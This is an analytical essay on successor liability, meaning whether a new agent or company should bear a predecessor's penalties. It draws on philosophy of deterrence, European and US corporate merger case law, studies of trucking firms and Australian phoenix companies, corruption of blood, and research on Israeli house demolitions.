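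The view that it can be right to intend retaliation that would be wrong to carry out contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. It also has odd consequences. A rational and morally good agent could not form the intention, because it would know that it had conclusive reasons not to retaliate. It might therefore be right for such an agent to corrupt itself, perhaps through a re-education programme that made it vengeful. An agent that was already vengeful might be wrong to reform.

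A defender can also delegate retaliation to a vengeful person or an automatic machine. Kavka adds that the defender could instead alter its own future self to be willing to retaliate. A human would find this difficult, but an agent that can edit its own code might not. If creators rewrite themselves to escape punishment, the neighbour could rewrite itself to insist on punishment. But it might also be able to undo the change in April, and a creator that expected this would not be deterred.

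Others reject one half of Kavka's paradox. Anthony Kenny argued that it is wrong even to form the intention. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, rejects that argument but thinks there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence. David Gauthier held that if it was right to form the intention, it is right to carry it out. His view would help defenders of successor liability most, because if the threat was justified in January, collecting the 300 in April would be too. *Devils Bargains*, a reply to Gauthier, agrees with Kavka but warns that most cases of deterrence don't raise the paradox.

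Kavka's argument applies to threats against someone other than the wrongdoer, since in the situations he defines the sanction would fall on innocent people. But the offence must also be extremely harmful, and the intention must be very likely to prevent it. He expects few real cases, because bluffing will usually be a promising alternative. An extra 50 units a month is nowhere near harmful enough. The threat is also too unreliable, since in the earlier illustration with a hundred creators, 60 cheated despite it and 30 successors were penalised. Kavka limits his argument to cases with at most a small risk of doing something that moral absolutists always forbid, such as vicarious punishment.

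The argument might apply if overdrawing could break the dam and drown a town, and if the creator cared a great deal about its successor. Even then, it would justify only the intention to punish the successor. If the creator broke the dam anyway, the neighbour should not carry out that intention.

### Whether a right to threaten includes a right to punish

Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, tries to justify punishment by first justifying the threat of it. He argues that people have a right to protect themselves by threatening to punish offenders, and that if making the threat did not violate an offender's rights, carrying it out doesn't either.

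Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, explains the reasoning with the example of an automatic machine. Suppose people could build a machine that would harm anyone who committed a certain wrong, and nobody could switch it off for a fixed time. Setting it up and warning everyone would make innocent people safer. Potential wrongdoers could hardly complain, because they have no right to commit the wrong and the machine will harm them only if they ignore the warning. On Quinn's view, threatening and then punishing is morally much the same as using the machine.

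At the reservoir, the device could be a meter that automatically deducted 300 from the account of any agent that overdrew. This would solve the time-inconsistency problem, since nobody would have to decide in April whether to carry out the threat. Farrell objects that an ordinary threat is different because someone must still make that choice. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, adds that people who set up such a device foresee the harm it will do but, unlike people who punish, do not intend it.

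A prior threat may still make some difference. Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, suggests that a parent who has made a legitimate threat may be allowed to take something away from a child even if that would have been wrong without the threat. But this seems fair only if the parent takes it from the child who ignored the threat. Taking it from a younger sister would need another justification.

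Quinn's argument does not justify punishing the successor, for the same reason. If the meter deducts the 300 in April, the successor bears the loss even though it was the creator that ignored the warning. According to Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, Quinn denies that a right of self-protection justifies punishing even an aggressor solely to deter others, because that would use the aggressor as a means. Otsuka disagrees, but their dispute is about aggressors, not innocent successors.

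Cogley discusses a closer parallel from the philosopher David Boonin. Suppose a government could deter more crime by punishing offenders' children along with the offenders, saving five innocent people for every child it punished. Boonin thinks that anyone who justifies punishment as a form of self-defence would have to accept punishing the children. Cogley replies that self-defence allows us to shift a harm only onto the person whose wrongdoing made that harm unavoidable. In an example he quotes from Deirdre Golash, Charles Manson's cellmate is threatening someone's life, and the victim may not kill Manson to distract the cellmate, whatever else Manson has done.

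Farrell's version of this rule also covers the danger that others will attack if the victim does nothing. An attacker who creates that danger has forced the victim to choose between harming him and being less safe, so the victim may harm him. In the reservoir case, however, the creator who forced that choice on the neighbour is no longer there.

Bronsther (2018), in *Two Theories of Deterrent Punishment*, holds that we must not sacrifice people to reduce threats they aren't responsible for. He thinks the state may punish an offender to deter others, because the offender has made everyone less secure and owes them repair. If the offender remains committed to crime, the state may also punish him in collective self-defence. A reformed successor has not made anyone less secure or planned to. A successor that intends to go back to 150 units is part of the present threat, so the self-defence argument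 might apply to it.

### When every successor pays the same

Charging every successor the full 300, however, gives the creator no reason to spend anything on making its successor honest. By March the creator has already taken the water, and an honest successor will be charged as much as a dishonest one. Diamantis made a similar argument about companies that get no credit for reform.

Emons finds a related difficulty with offenders who have limited wealth. Suppose someone owns 300 and has two opportunities to commit a crime that brings in 100. The cheapest way to deter both crimes is to threaten to take all 300 the first time the authorities catch the offender and nothing the second time. An offender can face the second fine only after paying the first, so money reserved for the second fine is less likely to be collected. With this threat, the authorities have to detect only half of all crimes,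 whereas equal fines of 150 would require detecting two-thirds.

But someone who has just lost everything has no reason not to offend again. The authorities may therefore prefer to take only 100 and keep the threat of taking the other 200 to deter the second crime. In Emons's model, they will do this if the second crime would cause more than 200 in harm. Potential offenders can foresee this, so the threat to take everything is no longer credible.

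At the reservoir, the judge could charge cooperative successors less. Suppose a creator cares about its successor as much as itself and can make the successor cooperative for an extra 30. Suppose also that the judge can tell which successors are cooperative, and charges them only a share of the 300 and the others the full amount. A creator that cheats and builds an uncooperative successor still expects to end up 60 worse off. It can reduce the expected penalty by spending the extra 30 to make the successor cooperative.

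| Share of the 300 that a cooperative successor pays | Creator's result if it cheats and builds a cooperative successor | Creator's result if it cheats and builds an uncooperative one | What the creator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +60 | −60 | Cheats and builds a cooperative successor |
| 0.2 | +30 | −60 | Cheats and builds a cooperative successor |
| 0.6 | −30 | −60 | Does not cheat, but would build a cooperative successor if it had |
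| 0.9 | −75 | −60 | Does not cheat, but would build an uncooperative successor if it had |
| 1 | −90 | −60 | Does not cheat, but would build an uncooperative successor if it had |

The share has to be above 0.4 to deter cheating, because at 0.4 the creator expects to lose 60, exactly what it would gain. It has to be below 0.8 to encourage cooperation, because at 0.8 a cooperative successor saves 60 half the time, which only offsets the 30 spent making it cooperative. Any share between 0.4 and 0.8 therefore deters cheating and still makes cooperation the better choice for a creator that has cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged its chances.

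The same reasoning works for other figures. Let *g* be the gain, *c* the cost of a successor, *k* the extra cost of making it cooperative, and *L* the expected loss under full liability, which is the chance of detection times the sanction. The share charged to a cooperative successor must be more than (*g* − *c* − *k*)/*L* to deter cheating and less than (*L* − *k*)/*L* to encourage cooperation. Because *k* cancels out, some share meets both conditions whenever *g* − *c* is less than *L*, which is also the condition for full liability to deter the creator. So whenever charging every successor in full would work, some lower charge for cooperative successors would also work.

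In some cases that charge is zero or less. If making a successor cooperative costs more than 90, the judge can exempt cooperative successors entirely, because building one uses up the creator's whole profit. If it costs more than 150, even a complete exemption won't persuade a creator to build one, and the judge would have to offer a reward.

On the original figures, a cooperative successor has to pay at least 120, or 0.4 of the full sanction of 300. Raising the full sanction to 600 lowers the minimum share to 0.2, but the successor still has to pay 120. Reading the meter more often helps the successor more, because a 90% chance of detection lowers the minimum payment to about 67. Even at the original detection rate, if the successor still holds the 100 from the sales, the neighbour can recover that and has to take only a little over 20 more, which could come from a bond.

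A discount has its own problem of time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents, which encourage people to invent things, although once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it. Similarly, a neighbour that receives the fines might promise a discount in January and demand the full 300 in April. If creators expected this, they would have no reason to make their successors cooperative.

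### What these figures leave out

Creators that cheat despite the threat often do so because they care little about their successors, so a small reduction in the sanction for cooperative successors won't persuade them to build one. A creator that gives its successor's interests a weight of 0.3 would build a cooperative successor only if that successor received less than a third of the sanction.

This matters if the judge has to set one share for everybody. In the earlier example of a hundred creators with different weights, if cooperative successors pay two-thirds or more, the same 40 creators are deterred as under full liability, and the other 60 cheat and leave uncooperative successors. If cooperative successors pay half, only 20 creators are deterred, while 40 cheat and leave cooperative successors and 40 cheat and leave uncooperative ones. With the lower charge, 20 more creators cheat,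 taking 2,000 extra units in total. But there are also 20 fewer uncooperative successors, which together would have taken 1,000 extra units a month. The lower charge therefore saves water only if those successors would have gone on cheating for more than two months.

The meters may also be wrong. If one reading in twenty falsely shows that an honest agent has overdrawn, an honest agent loses an average of 7.5 a quarter. This makes cheating slightly more attractive, so the minimum share rises from 0.4 to 0.45.

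Doubts about sincerity are more damaging. Suppose half of all uncooperative successors can pass as cooperative and get the discount. Building a cooperative successor is then worth the extra 30 only if the share is below 0.6, so the judge has to choose a share between 0.4 and 0.6. If two-thirds can pass, no share will both deter cheating and encourage cooperation.

The calculation also leaves out the injustice of penalising an innocent agent. A charge of 120 is lighter than one of 300, but the same objections apply. Letting cooperative successors off completely would answer those objections, but each creator in the table would then gain 60 by cheating, unless a bond or the recovery of gains removed the profit.

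### Threats that keep bad rules in place

All this assumes that the agreement is worth enforcing. The folk theorems of game theory apply to games that patient players repeat indefinitely. In such games, threats can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour, even one that every player dislikes, as long as it leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it.

Suppose ten agents share the reservoir, and an old rule requires each to pour away 30 of its 100 units every month. If an agent keeps the 30, the others shut off its pumps for the next month, so it loses the 70 units it would otherwise have kept. Shutting off the pumps is a nuisance, but any agent that refuses to help has its own pumps shut off too. So all ten keep pouring water away, although they would all be better off without the rule.

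If successors are exempt, an agent can keep its water in March and replace itself before the others respond. Successor liability would prevent this, just as it does when an agent breaks a useful rule. Harsher sanctions also make more rules enforceable, including worse ones, because agents will put up with more to avoid punishment.

The folk theorems show which patterns of behaviour threats could sustain, not which ones will arise. Agents that can talk to each other might agree to stop pouring water away, but they may find this difficult if they also punish anyone who proposes a change. It would be safer to make successors liable only under rules that the agents regularly review and can criticise without penalty.

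## What happens when companies close and reopen to escape penalties

Company owners have long built successors, because they can close one company, register another and move the equipment across in a few days. Courts have often had to decide whether the new company owes what the old one owed. There is also some evidence about how companies behave when the law lets them leave liabilities behind.

### American rules for buyers

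When one company buys another's equipment, contracts and customers, American civil law usually leaves the seller's liabilities with the seller. The people the seller owes can collect from the sale price. Suppose the agents at the reservoir are companies, and the cheat sells its pumps to a stranger for their full value of 500. The neighbour can collect the 300 it is owed from that money, so it doesn't need to pursue the buyer.

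A rule with no exceptions would be easy to abuse. Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* (2026), an article by lawyers at the firm Steptoe, lists four situations in which the buyer is liable:

- It agreed to take on the liabilities, expressly or by implication.
- The sale was a merger in all but name.
- The buyer merely continues the seller's business as the same enterprise.
- The parties arranged the sale fraudulently, to evade liability.

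Courts give more weight to whether the owners, managers and operations have stayed the same than to what the parties called the deal. If the cheat's owner registered a second company and sold it the pumps for a nominal price, the neighbour could probably rely on both of the last two exceptions. The fraud exception overlaps with fraudulent transfer law and depends on what the parties intended, while the continuation exception can apply even if the owner has sincerely reformed.

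According to Diamantis, criminal law has an "arguably very simple" rule that successors are always liable. American courts once compared a dissolved company to a dead person, and a prosecution ended when the company dissolved. Courts and legislatures later borrowed the successor rules of civil law, many of which exist to protect creditors. Today a company that survives a merger is liable for the crimes of the company it absorbed, even if the owners or managers change.

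"Always" is a little too strong, even by Diamantis's own account. If a company sells its assets, only a minority of states will treat the sale as a merger in disguise, and Delaware generally won't. The law is also unsettled when a company splits in two. In civil cases, the two halves can usually agree on who takes which liabilities. Diamantis doubts that criminal courts would accept such an agreement, because the parties could assign all the guilt to an empty company. He expects both halves to remain liable, so prosecutors could charge either or both.

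### How prosecutors use the rule

Prosecutors don't charge every successor they could. Since 2023, the US Justice Department has had a policy of presuming that it will not prosecute buyers that report crimes they discover at a company they have acquired. To qualify, a buyer must report the crime within 180 days of completing the purchase, cooperate, fix the problem within a year and give up the gains. According to Financier Worldwide, the department first publicly acknowledged using this policy in June 2025, in a case where the private equity firm White Deer had reported sanctions and export violations at Unicat, a company it had bought. The department declined to prosecute White Deer, but took action against Unicat and the individuals responsible.

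Other agencies may be less forgiving. In 2020 the electronics company Keysight agreed to pay the US sanctions office $473,157 over exports to Iran that Anite, a Finnish company, made before Keysight bought it.

The Justice Department's policy closely resembles a rule that exempts cooperative successors and recovers the gains. At the reservoir, that rule left the creator with a profit whenever it had a good chance of escaping detection. The policy probably weakens deterrence less than the rule did there, because the department can still pursue the company that broke the law and the people who ran it, while at the reservoir no such wrongdoer is left to pursue in April.

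### Economic continuity in Europe

European courts often ask whether the same business has carried on, whatever has happened to the company that ran it. The leading case on damages is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Vantaan kaupunki v Skanska Industrial Solutions Oy and Others* (2019), usually called *Skanska*. Between 1994 and 2002, asphalt companies in Finland agreed on prices and shared out contracts. Three other companies bought all the shares in three members of the cartel, wound those members up and took over their business, all before the Finnish competition authority proposed any fines in March 2004. The city of Vantaa, which had paid too much for its roads, sued the three buyers.

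Finnish law generally held only the company that caused the damage liable. A court could make an exception if someone had used the corporate structure in a reprehensible or artificial way to avoid liability. The buyers argued that they were separate companies and that the city should have made its claim while the old ones were being wound up. The city won at first but lost on appeal, and Finland's supreme court then asked the EU court which rules applied.

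The EU court agreed that liability for breaking competition law is personal, but held that it belongs to the "undertaking", meaning the economic unit that carries on the business. An undertaking can consist of several companies and outlive any of them. If the old and new companies are economically identical, a change of legal form doesn't create a new undertaking free of the old one's liability. Otherwise, the court said, companies could escape "by simply changing their identity" and defeat the purpose of the rules. It held that the buyers could be liable for the damage. Fasoula (2019), in *Extending the Principle of Economic Continuity to Private Enforcement of Competition Law*, warns that anyone restructuring a company will now need long and complex checks, since buyers could face claims in any member state.

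*Skanska* was about compensation, which the identity principle doesn't forbid, but *Carrefour France v. France* (European Court of Human Rights, 2019) was about a penalty. French inspectors suspected a Carrefour subsidiary of extracting excessive advantages from 22 suppliers, and the government took it to court in 2006. In January 2009, shortly before the first judgment, the subsidiary's parent company dissolved it and absorbed its business. A court later fined the parent 60,000 euros, and the parent complained that it was being punished for someone else's offence.

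The fine could have been as high as two million euros, and the European Court of Human Rights treated it as criminal under the right to a fair trial, so the rule that only the offender may be punished applied. The court said that convicting one human for another's offence would plainly violate this rule. But it held that the fine didn't, because the absorbed company was "not really 'another'". Its contracts, staff and business had all passed to the parent, and the offence had been committed in the course of that business. The court also accepted the French argument that companies could avoid every fine by merging if the rule applied to them mechanically.

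Until 2020, French criminal courts compared a company absorbed in a merger to a person who had died. The Cour de cassation (2020), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, abandoned that comparison on 25 November that year, calling its own earlier view "anthropomorphic". The case began with a fire in 2002 at a warehouse where a company called Intradis stored archives. Fifteen years later, a few months before Intradis was due in court, Iron Mountain absorbed it. An absorbed company loses its legal existence, but nobody sells off its property or dismisses its staff, and its shareholders receive shares in the company that absorbs it. Because the activity continues, the court saw no reason to treat the two companies as distinct.

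The judgment limits the new rule. An absorbing company can face a fine or confiscation but no other penalty, and it can use any defence the absorbed company could have used. The rule covers only mergers within the scope of an EU directive on public limited companies. It also covers only mergers agreed after the judgment, because companies that merged earlier could not have foreseen it, so the general rule did not apply to Iron Mountain.

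None of these limits protects a company that merges to escape penalties. The Cour de cassation's press release on the case, *Transfert de responsabilité pénale entre sociétés lors d’une opération de fusion-absorption* (2020), explains that such a merger is a fraud on the law. Courts may then impose any penalty the offence carries, on any kind of company, whatever the date of the merger. Investigators could therefore still examine why Iron Mountain had absorbed Intradis.

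All three courts hold the later company liable because the business is the same and because exempting the company would make penalties too easy to escape. Delvaux (2020), in *La personnalité des peines dans le cadre de la « succession » de sociétés*, thinks the continuing activity decided *Carrefour*. This matters because the ease of escaping penalties could not by itself have shown that the parent was the offender.

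If continuing the same activity is enough for liability, the sincere successor at the reservoir would be liable despite its change of character. It runs the same pumps and controls the same account, so it would count as the same enterprise. Diamantis would look for the fault that caused the wrong and would not hold this successor liable. The European rule is much easier to apply, since a court can check contracts and payrolls without asking whether anyone has reformed. But its authority comes from cases about companies, which the Strasbourg court expressly distinguished from humans. Anyone who thinks the successor has interests of its own, as a person does, can accept *Carrefour* and still object to the 300.

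### When a buyer makes the seller pay

Before a merger, the absorbing company can order a detailed audit of the other company and demand guarantees about its liabilities. The Cour de cassation cites a 2015 EU judgment on this point, in answer to the possible objection that a merger could leave French shareholders with fines they knew nothing about. The absorbing company can also decline to merge. It therefore has much of the fair opportunity to avoid a penalty that Hart's principle requires, whereas an agent built in March never had that opportunity.

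Successor liability can also deter a seller that doesn't care what happens to its successor, by lowering the price a buyer will pay. Suppose the cheat at the reservoir wants to sell its business, which is worth 500 without liabilities, and there is a one-in-two chance that a meter reading will cost the new owner 300. A buyer that knows about the cheating will offer only 350. The cheat has gained 100 from the extra water and lost 150 on the sale, so it would have done better to stay honest. This seller is deterred even at a weight of zero, whereas in the earlier calculation, where a creator kept 90 after spending 10 on its successor, the same expected loss deterred only creators with a weight above 0.6.

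A lower sale price doesn't deter cheating if the buyer can't tell which sellers have cheated. If one seller in ten has, a buyer will expect to lose 15 on average and offer everyone 485 instead of 500. A seller loses that 15 whether or not it cheats, so a cheat still gains its full 100, and honest sellers bear most of the cost. The buyer can demand a promise that the seller will repay any penalty, but the promise is worth little if the seller then dissolves. Having a third party hold part of the price for a year solves that problem, much as a bond would. As Financier Worldwide points out, these arrangements only settle whether the buyer or the seller bears the loss, and the government can still charge the buyer.

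Successor liability can deter wrongdoing in real sales because buyers can ask questions and pay less for a company that carries liability. This mechanism doesn't work in the reservoir case, where the creator builds its own successor and there is no buyer or sale price. It also does little about small firms whose owners close them and start again.

### Trucking firms that reopened under new names

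In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, and 17 passengers died. Federal regulators had ordered the operator off the road two months earlier, but it had kept operating under a new identity. Officials call firms that do this chameleon carriers. At the time, a banned carrier could apply online using its old name, address and telephone number, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had no procedure for detecting it.

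The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how common it was for motor carriers to close and reopen to escape penalties. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) compared the names, addresses, telephone numbers and other details of every carrier that applied to register from 2005 to 2010 with those of carriers registered since 1974. It kept only the matches in which the older carrier had a motive to disappear, such as a history of safety violations.

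This method identified 759 suspect applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010, fewer than 2% of the roughly 66,000 carriers that applied in 2010. But 18% of the suspects had been involved in a severe crash, compared with 6% of the other new applicants. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, GAO counted 217 deaths and 3,561 injuries in crashes involving suspect carriers over the six years.

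The figures suggest that a new registration did not usually mean a safer firm, but they don't show that the chance to reopen made anyone drive worse. GAO chose the suspects partly because they resembled carriers with bad records, so a worse safety record was to be expected. Thousands of new applicants also leave the industry soon after applying, and firms that drive very little have few crashes, which may account for part of the gap. GAO also did not prove that each suspect was a chameleon, and owners can have innocent reasons for setting up a new company, such as a divorce, a death or a move to another state.

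GAO didn't measure deterrence, which would require comparing similar carriers that faced different chances of losing their old records. But its findings show why a legal rule about successors may deter very little in practice. FMCSA was unsure whether it had to prove its cases under state or federal law, so its staff gathered evidence for both. Proceedings were slow and expensive, carriers could obtain several registration numbers, and the maximum fines were low. Until then the agency had investigated every new bus company and household mover, but these were only 2% of applicants.

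Enforcement has since improved. In 2012 FMCSA adopted a rule that lets it order a reopened carrier off the road and combine its safety record with its predecessor's. It also trained more than 850 people, including auditors, to recognise chameleons. It began testing a screening method based on GAO's in 2013 and extended its checks to all new applicants in February 2016. GAO marked its recommendations as implemented, which shows that the agency now checks for reopened carriers, but not how many have given up trying to reopen or whether crashes have fallen.

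### Phoenix companies in Australia

Australians use the term "phoenix company" for a business that starts again after its owners have let the old company fail. Typically, the directors move the valuable assets to a new company for little or nothing, and the old one goes into liquidation owing taxes, wages and suppliers' bills. Some people do this several times.

Three Australian government agencies commissioned the accounting firm PwC to estimate the cost. *The Economic Impacts of Potential Illegal Phoenix Activity* (2018) put the direct cost in the 2015–16 financial year at between 2.85 and 5.13 billion Australian dollars. Most of the uncertainty is about unpaid suppliers, who lost between 1.2 and 3.2 billion. Employees lost between 31 and 298 million, and the government about 1.7 billion.

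The word "potential" in the title matters because company records aren't a reliable way to tell which directors planned the failure. Many companies fail without any wrongdoing, and a new company that takes over a failed one's premises and staff may be saving a sound business. The estimate also measures what creditors lost, and successor liability wouldn't have prevented all of those losses, because some of these companies would have failed anyway, still owing money.

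Parliament responded in 2020 with a law against "creditor-defeating dispositions", which keep a company's property from its creditors by transferring it for less than it is worth. Directors who make these transfers and advisers who encourage them can go to prison. The corporate regulator can order whoever received the property to return it. The law also limits directors' ability to backdate their resignations, which some had done to avoid blame for what happened near the company's end.

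A second reform gives every director an identification number, which most existing directors had to obtain by the end of November 2022. A director keeps the number for life, even after changing names or moving abroad, so officials can see how many failed companies each person has run. Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar remedy for online traders who could change names for free.

These reforms allow the property to be recovered and expose the people who moved it, and their advisers, to penalties, but they don't make the new company liable for all the old one's debts. This is some evidence that deterrence doesn't require successor liability, at least in the view of a legislature that had studied the problem. But it doesn't show that the reforms deter phoenix activity. An estimate made before they began can't show that either, and a fall in phoenix activity during 2020 and 2021 would be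 hard to interpret because the government temporarily protected struggling companies from insolvency during the pandemic.

### Pollution after a ruling that protected parent companies

The best evidence that companies respond to how far liability extends comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), a study of US parent companies and their subsidiaries by the economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel. Federal law makes those who operate a polluted site pay to clean it up. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's site. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court settled on a narrow rule. A parent is liable if it ran the site itself, or in the unusual cases where a court may disregard the legal separation between the two companies, but not just because it controls the subsidiary.

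The ruling greatly reduced parents' liability where courts had previously been strict with them, but changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel could therefore compare how emissions changed at subsidiaries' plants in the two groups. The comparison removes the effect of anything that raised pollution at all plants in 1998, such as a growing economy. They found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection. Higher output doesn't seem to explain the increase. The plants appear to have invested less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution.

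Unlike the trucking study, this one compares how similar firms behaved under different rules. It supports the general premise that an agent takes less care when someone else will bear the cost. It also indicates the size of the effect, since more than nine-tenths of the pollution would have happened under either rule.

The study is less informative about successors. A parent company already exists when its subsidiary decides how much to spend on filters, and it can order the subsidiary to spend more. Making the parent pay is closer to making an employer pay for an employee's wrong than to holding an agent liable for a wrong committed before it was built. The bills were also for cleanup, not punishment, and many of the emissions were legal. The ruling also didn't change what happened to a company that dissolved and reopened. A comparable test of successor liability would need a court ruling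 that suddenly exempted successors in some places and not others, and a record of what their predecessors did before and after the ruling.

### The people behind both companies

When a trucker closes one firm and opens another, the same person usually makes the decisions and keeps the profits. If the new firm has to pay the old one's fine, the person who broke the rules loses the money. In terms of the reservoir, the weight on the successor is close to 1. Successor liability might therefore work very well against these "chameleon carriers" but fail against a creator that doesn't care what happens to its successor.

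Holding the new firm liable is also easy to justify in these cases, because the owner would otherwise profit from a change of name. The same was true of Carrefour, where the parent was the subsidiary's only shareholder and chose to absorb it while the case was pending. The harder cases are more like the reservoir, such as when a large company buys a small one whose employee has hidden a crime, or when a company merges fifteen years after a fire that few of its current staff remember.

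A fine on a successor falls mostly on innocent shareholders and employees, as Diamantis complains. He quotes the legal scholar John Coffee: "When the corporation catches a cold, someone else sneezes." The same happens when the original company pays its own fine, so anyone who accepts corporate fines already accepts some of this harm to innocent people.

Companies can also spread a loss in ways a single agent can't. If a company with a thousand equal shareholders pays a fine of 300, each loses 0.3, and a shareholder who owns many different shares will hardly notice. Limited liability also means that no shareholder can lose more than their shares are worth. The successor at the reservoir would pay the whole 300 itself. Employees are less protected than shareholders, because few can spread their risk across many jobs in case one employer is held liable for a predecessor's crime.

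## What punishing relatives and groups has achieved

The creator at the reservoir, unlike a trucker who reopens under a new name, is gone by the time anyone is punished, so the threat of a penalty works only if the creator cares what will happen to someone else. Governments have often assumed that people will hold back to protect their families, and have disinherited traitors' descendants or destroyed the houses where attackers' relatives live.

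### Corruption of blood

Under English common law, a person condemned for treason forfeited his land and goods, and his blood became "corrupt". Joseph Story's *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833) explains that a person with corrupt blood could no longer inherit land, keep what he had inherited or leave it to anyone. The rule also blocked any inheritance that had to pass through him. If the Crown executed a father for treason and the grandfather then died, the grandson could not inherit the grandfather's estate. This went further than letting creditors collect from what a debtor leaves behind, since the grandson lost land that the traitor had never owned. The forfeiture of land also dated from the treason, so a traitor could not save his estate by selling it before his trial.

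The English jurist William Blackstone gave the usual defence of such forfeitures in a passage reprinted in *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 3* of The Founders' Constitution. He argued that a man who doesn't fear for himself may still fear for his children, and that all his relatives and dependants have a reason to stop him. Blackstone quotes Cicero, who admitted that it was harsh for children to be punished for their parents' crimes but thought the law was right to use parents' love for their children to keep the parents loyal to the republic.

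The United States Constitution rejects most punishment of a traitor's relatives. Congress may set the punishment for treason, but a conviction may not cause "Corruption of Blood, or Forfeiture except during the Life of the Person attainted". ("Attainted" here means condemned for treason.) Madison, in *Federalist, no. 43* (1788), explained that the clause stops Congress from extending the consequences of guilt "beyond the person of its author". The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 138* quotes another supporter, Tench Coxe, who praised it for protecting "unoffending families".

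The clause became important in the Civil War, when Congress passed a law to confiscate rebels' property. According to Justia's *Corruption of the Blood and Forfeiture*, the president doubted that the law was constitutional, so Congress added a resolution allowing the government to sell only a life estate, the right to hold the land until the rebel died. The rebel's children then inherited the land. Diamantis cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Wallach v. Van Riswick* (1875), which confirmed that the forfeiture did not include the children's share. A similar limit at the reservoir would leave the neighbour nothing to take in April, because the creator's life ended in March.

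Story objects that Blackstone considers only the offender, not the innocent people punished with him. He also thinks the rule was bad policy, because heirs whom a government has ruined have no reason to be loyal to it and may join anyone who offers them revenge. He adds that the prospect of sharing a traitor's property gave people a motive to accuse the rich. But Story and Blackstone both argue from human nature, and neither shows whether the rule prevented any treason.

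### House demolitions in the West Bank and Gaza

A suicide attacker closely resembles the reservoir creator because he is gone before anyone can punish him. Israel has tried to deter such attacks by demolishing attackers' homes under a regulation Britain introduced in 1945, when it governed Palestine. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, tested whether the demolitions deterred attacks during the second Palestinian uprising, from 2000 to 2005.

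The study distinguishes punitive demolitions from precautionary ones. In a punitive demolition, the army destroys or seals the home of someone suspected of, detained for or convicted of involvement in attacks on Israelis. In a precautionary demolition, it destroys a house because of its location, for example because it overlooks a road that settlers use, regardless of who lives there. The Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem supplied the date and place of each demolition, and the Israeli Security Agency supplied data on the 150 suicide attackers.

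Violent districts have both more attackers and more demolitions, so comparing districts makes punitive demolitions seem to increase the number of attackers. Benmelech and colleagues therefore compared each of 16 districts with itself in other months, adjusting for year-to-year changes in violence. They tested whether fewer attackers came from a district in the month after the army demolished more houses there.

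| | Punitive demolitions | Precautionary demolitions |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 2000–2005 | 2004–2005 |
| Houses | 628 | 1,172 |
| Residents of those houses | 4,073 | 10,778 |
| Change in attackers the next month, per extra house | About 6% fewer | About 5% more |
| Change for a typical swing in demolitions (one standard deviation) | 11.7% fewer | 48.7% more |

Per house demolished, the harmful and helpful effects are about equal. The harmful effect appears four times as large in the last row because the number of precautionary demolitions varied much more. The estimate for precautionary demolitions is less certain. It leaves out Rafah, on the Egyptian border, where the army demolished 619 houses in 2004. With Rafah included, the increase is smaller and could be due to chance.

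The army might have made arrests or imposed curfews while it was demolishing houses, and those measures, rather than the demolitions, could have prevented the attacks. Benmelech and colleagues controlled for curfews and killings but lacked local figures on arrests. They also point out that only 20 of the 628 punitive demolitions came directly after an attack. The timing of the others depended mostly on how long it took to identify a suspect and get court approval. The result barely changed when they excluded those 20.

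This is fairly good evidence that punitive demolitions reduced suicide attacks for a time. It is weaker evidence that concern for relatives was the reason, because the army also demolished the homes of people who had planned or helped with attacks. Those people often expected to live, so they stood to lose their own homes.

The effect also faded after about a month, and demolitions in one district had no measurable effect in others nearby. Yet the army applied the same policy everywhere, so a would-be attacker in the next district had as much reason to fear for his family. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted, or that people who walk past a ruined house every day may feel too humiliated to act. Under either explanation, people responded more to a recent demolition near them than to a rule they knew about. In January, a creator at the reservoir might know the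 rule but have no recent punishment nearby to respond to.

The study also cannot show how many attacks there would have been without the policy, because it compares districts that all faced the same threat of punishment. That threat may have deterred many people everywhere or hardly anyone. Benmelech and colleagues conclude that campaigns of terror begin and end mainly for political reasons.

### Later evidence and objections

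Critics of demolitions argue that they make Palestinians more hostile to Israel. Freedman and Klor (2022), in *When Deterrence Backfires*, compared the same demolitions with 25 opinion polls, each of 1,200 Palestinians. After precautionary demolitions, support for peace negotiations and for Fatah, the more moderate of the main parties, fell slightly in the district concerned. The change lasted at least 12 weeks, and more attacks followed in districts where opinion had hardened. Punitive demolitions generally had no clear effect on opinion. Freedman and Klor infer that Palestinians saw the punitive demolitions as aimed at people involved in attacks, even though families lost their homes too.

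The one exception in their results is that when they analysed both kinds of demolition together, using only data from 2004 and 2005, punitive demolitions were followed by lower support for negotiations in the next four weeks, though not over longer periods. The polls also covered whole districts, so they cannot show the feelings of the families who had lost their homes, who are the closest equivalent to Story's ruined heirs.

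Freedman and Klor cite two studies of other conflicts that found indiscriminate force reduced later attacks, including one on the Russian army in Chechnya, and a third that found it increased them. In the interview *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?* (2021), Klor described the evidence on Israel's own policies as mixed.

Israel suspended punitive demolitions in 2005, and the reason is disputed. Foreign Policy in Focus reports that internal studies had shown them ineffective. But Udi Shani, the general who led the review, told The New Republic that there had never been any such analysis. He said most of the military and security officials involved wanted to continue the demolitions, and that his committee opposed them for both moral and public relations reasons.

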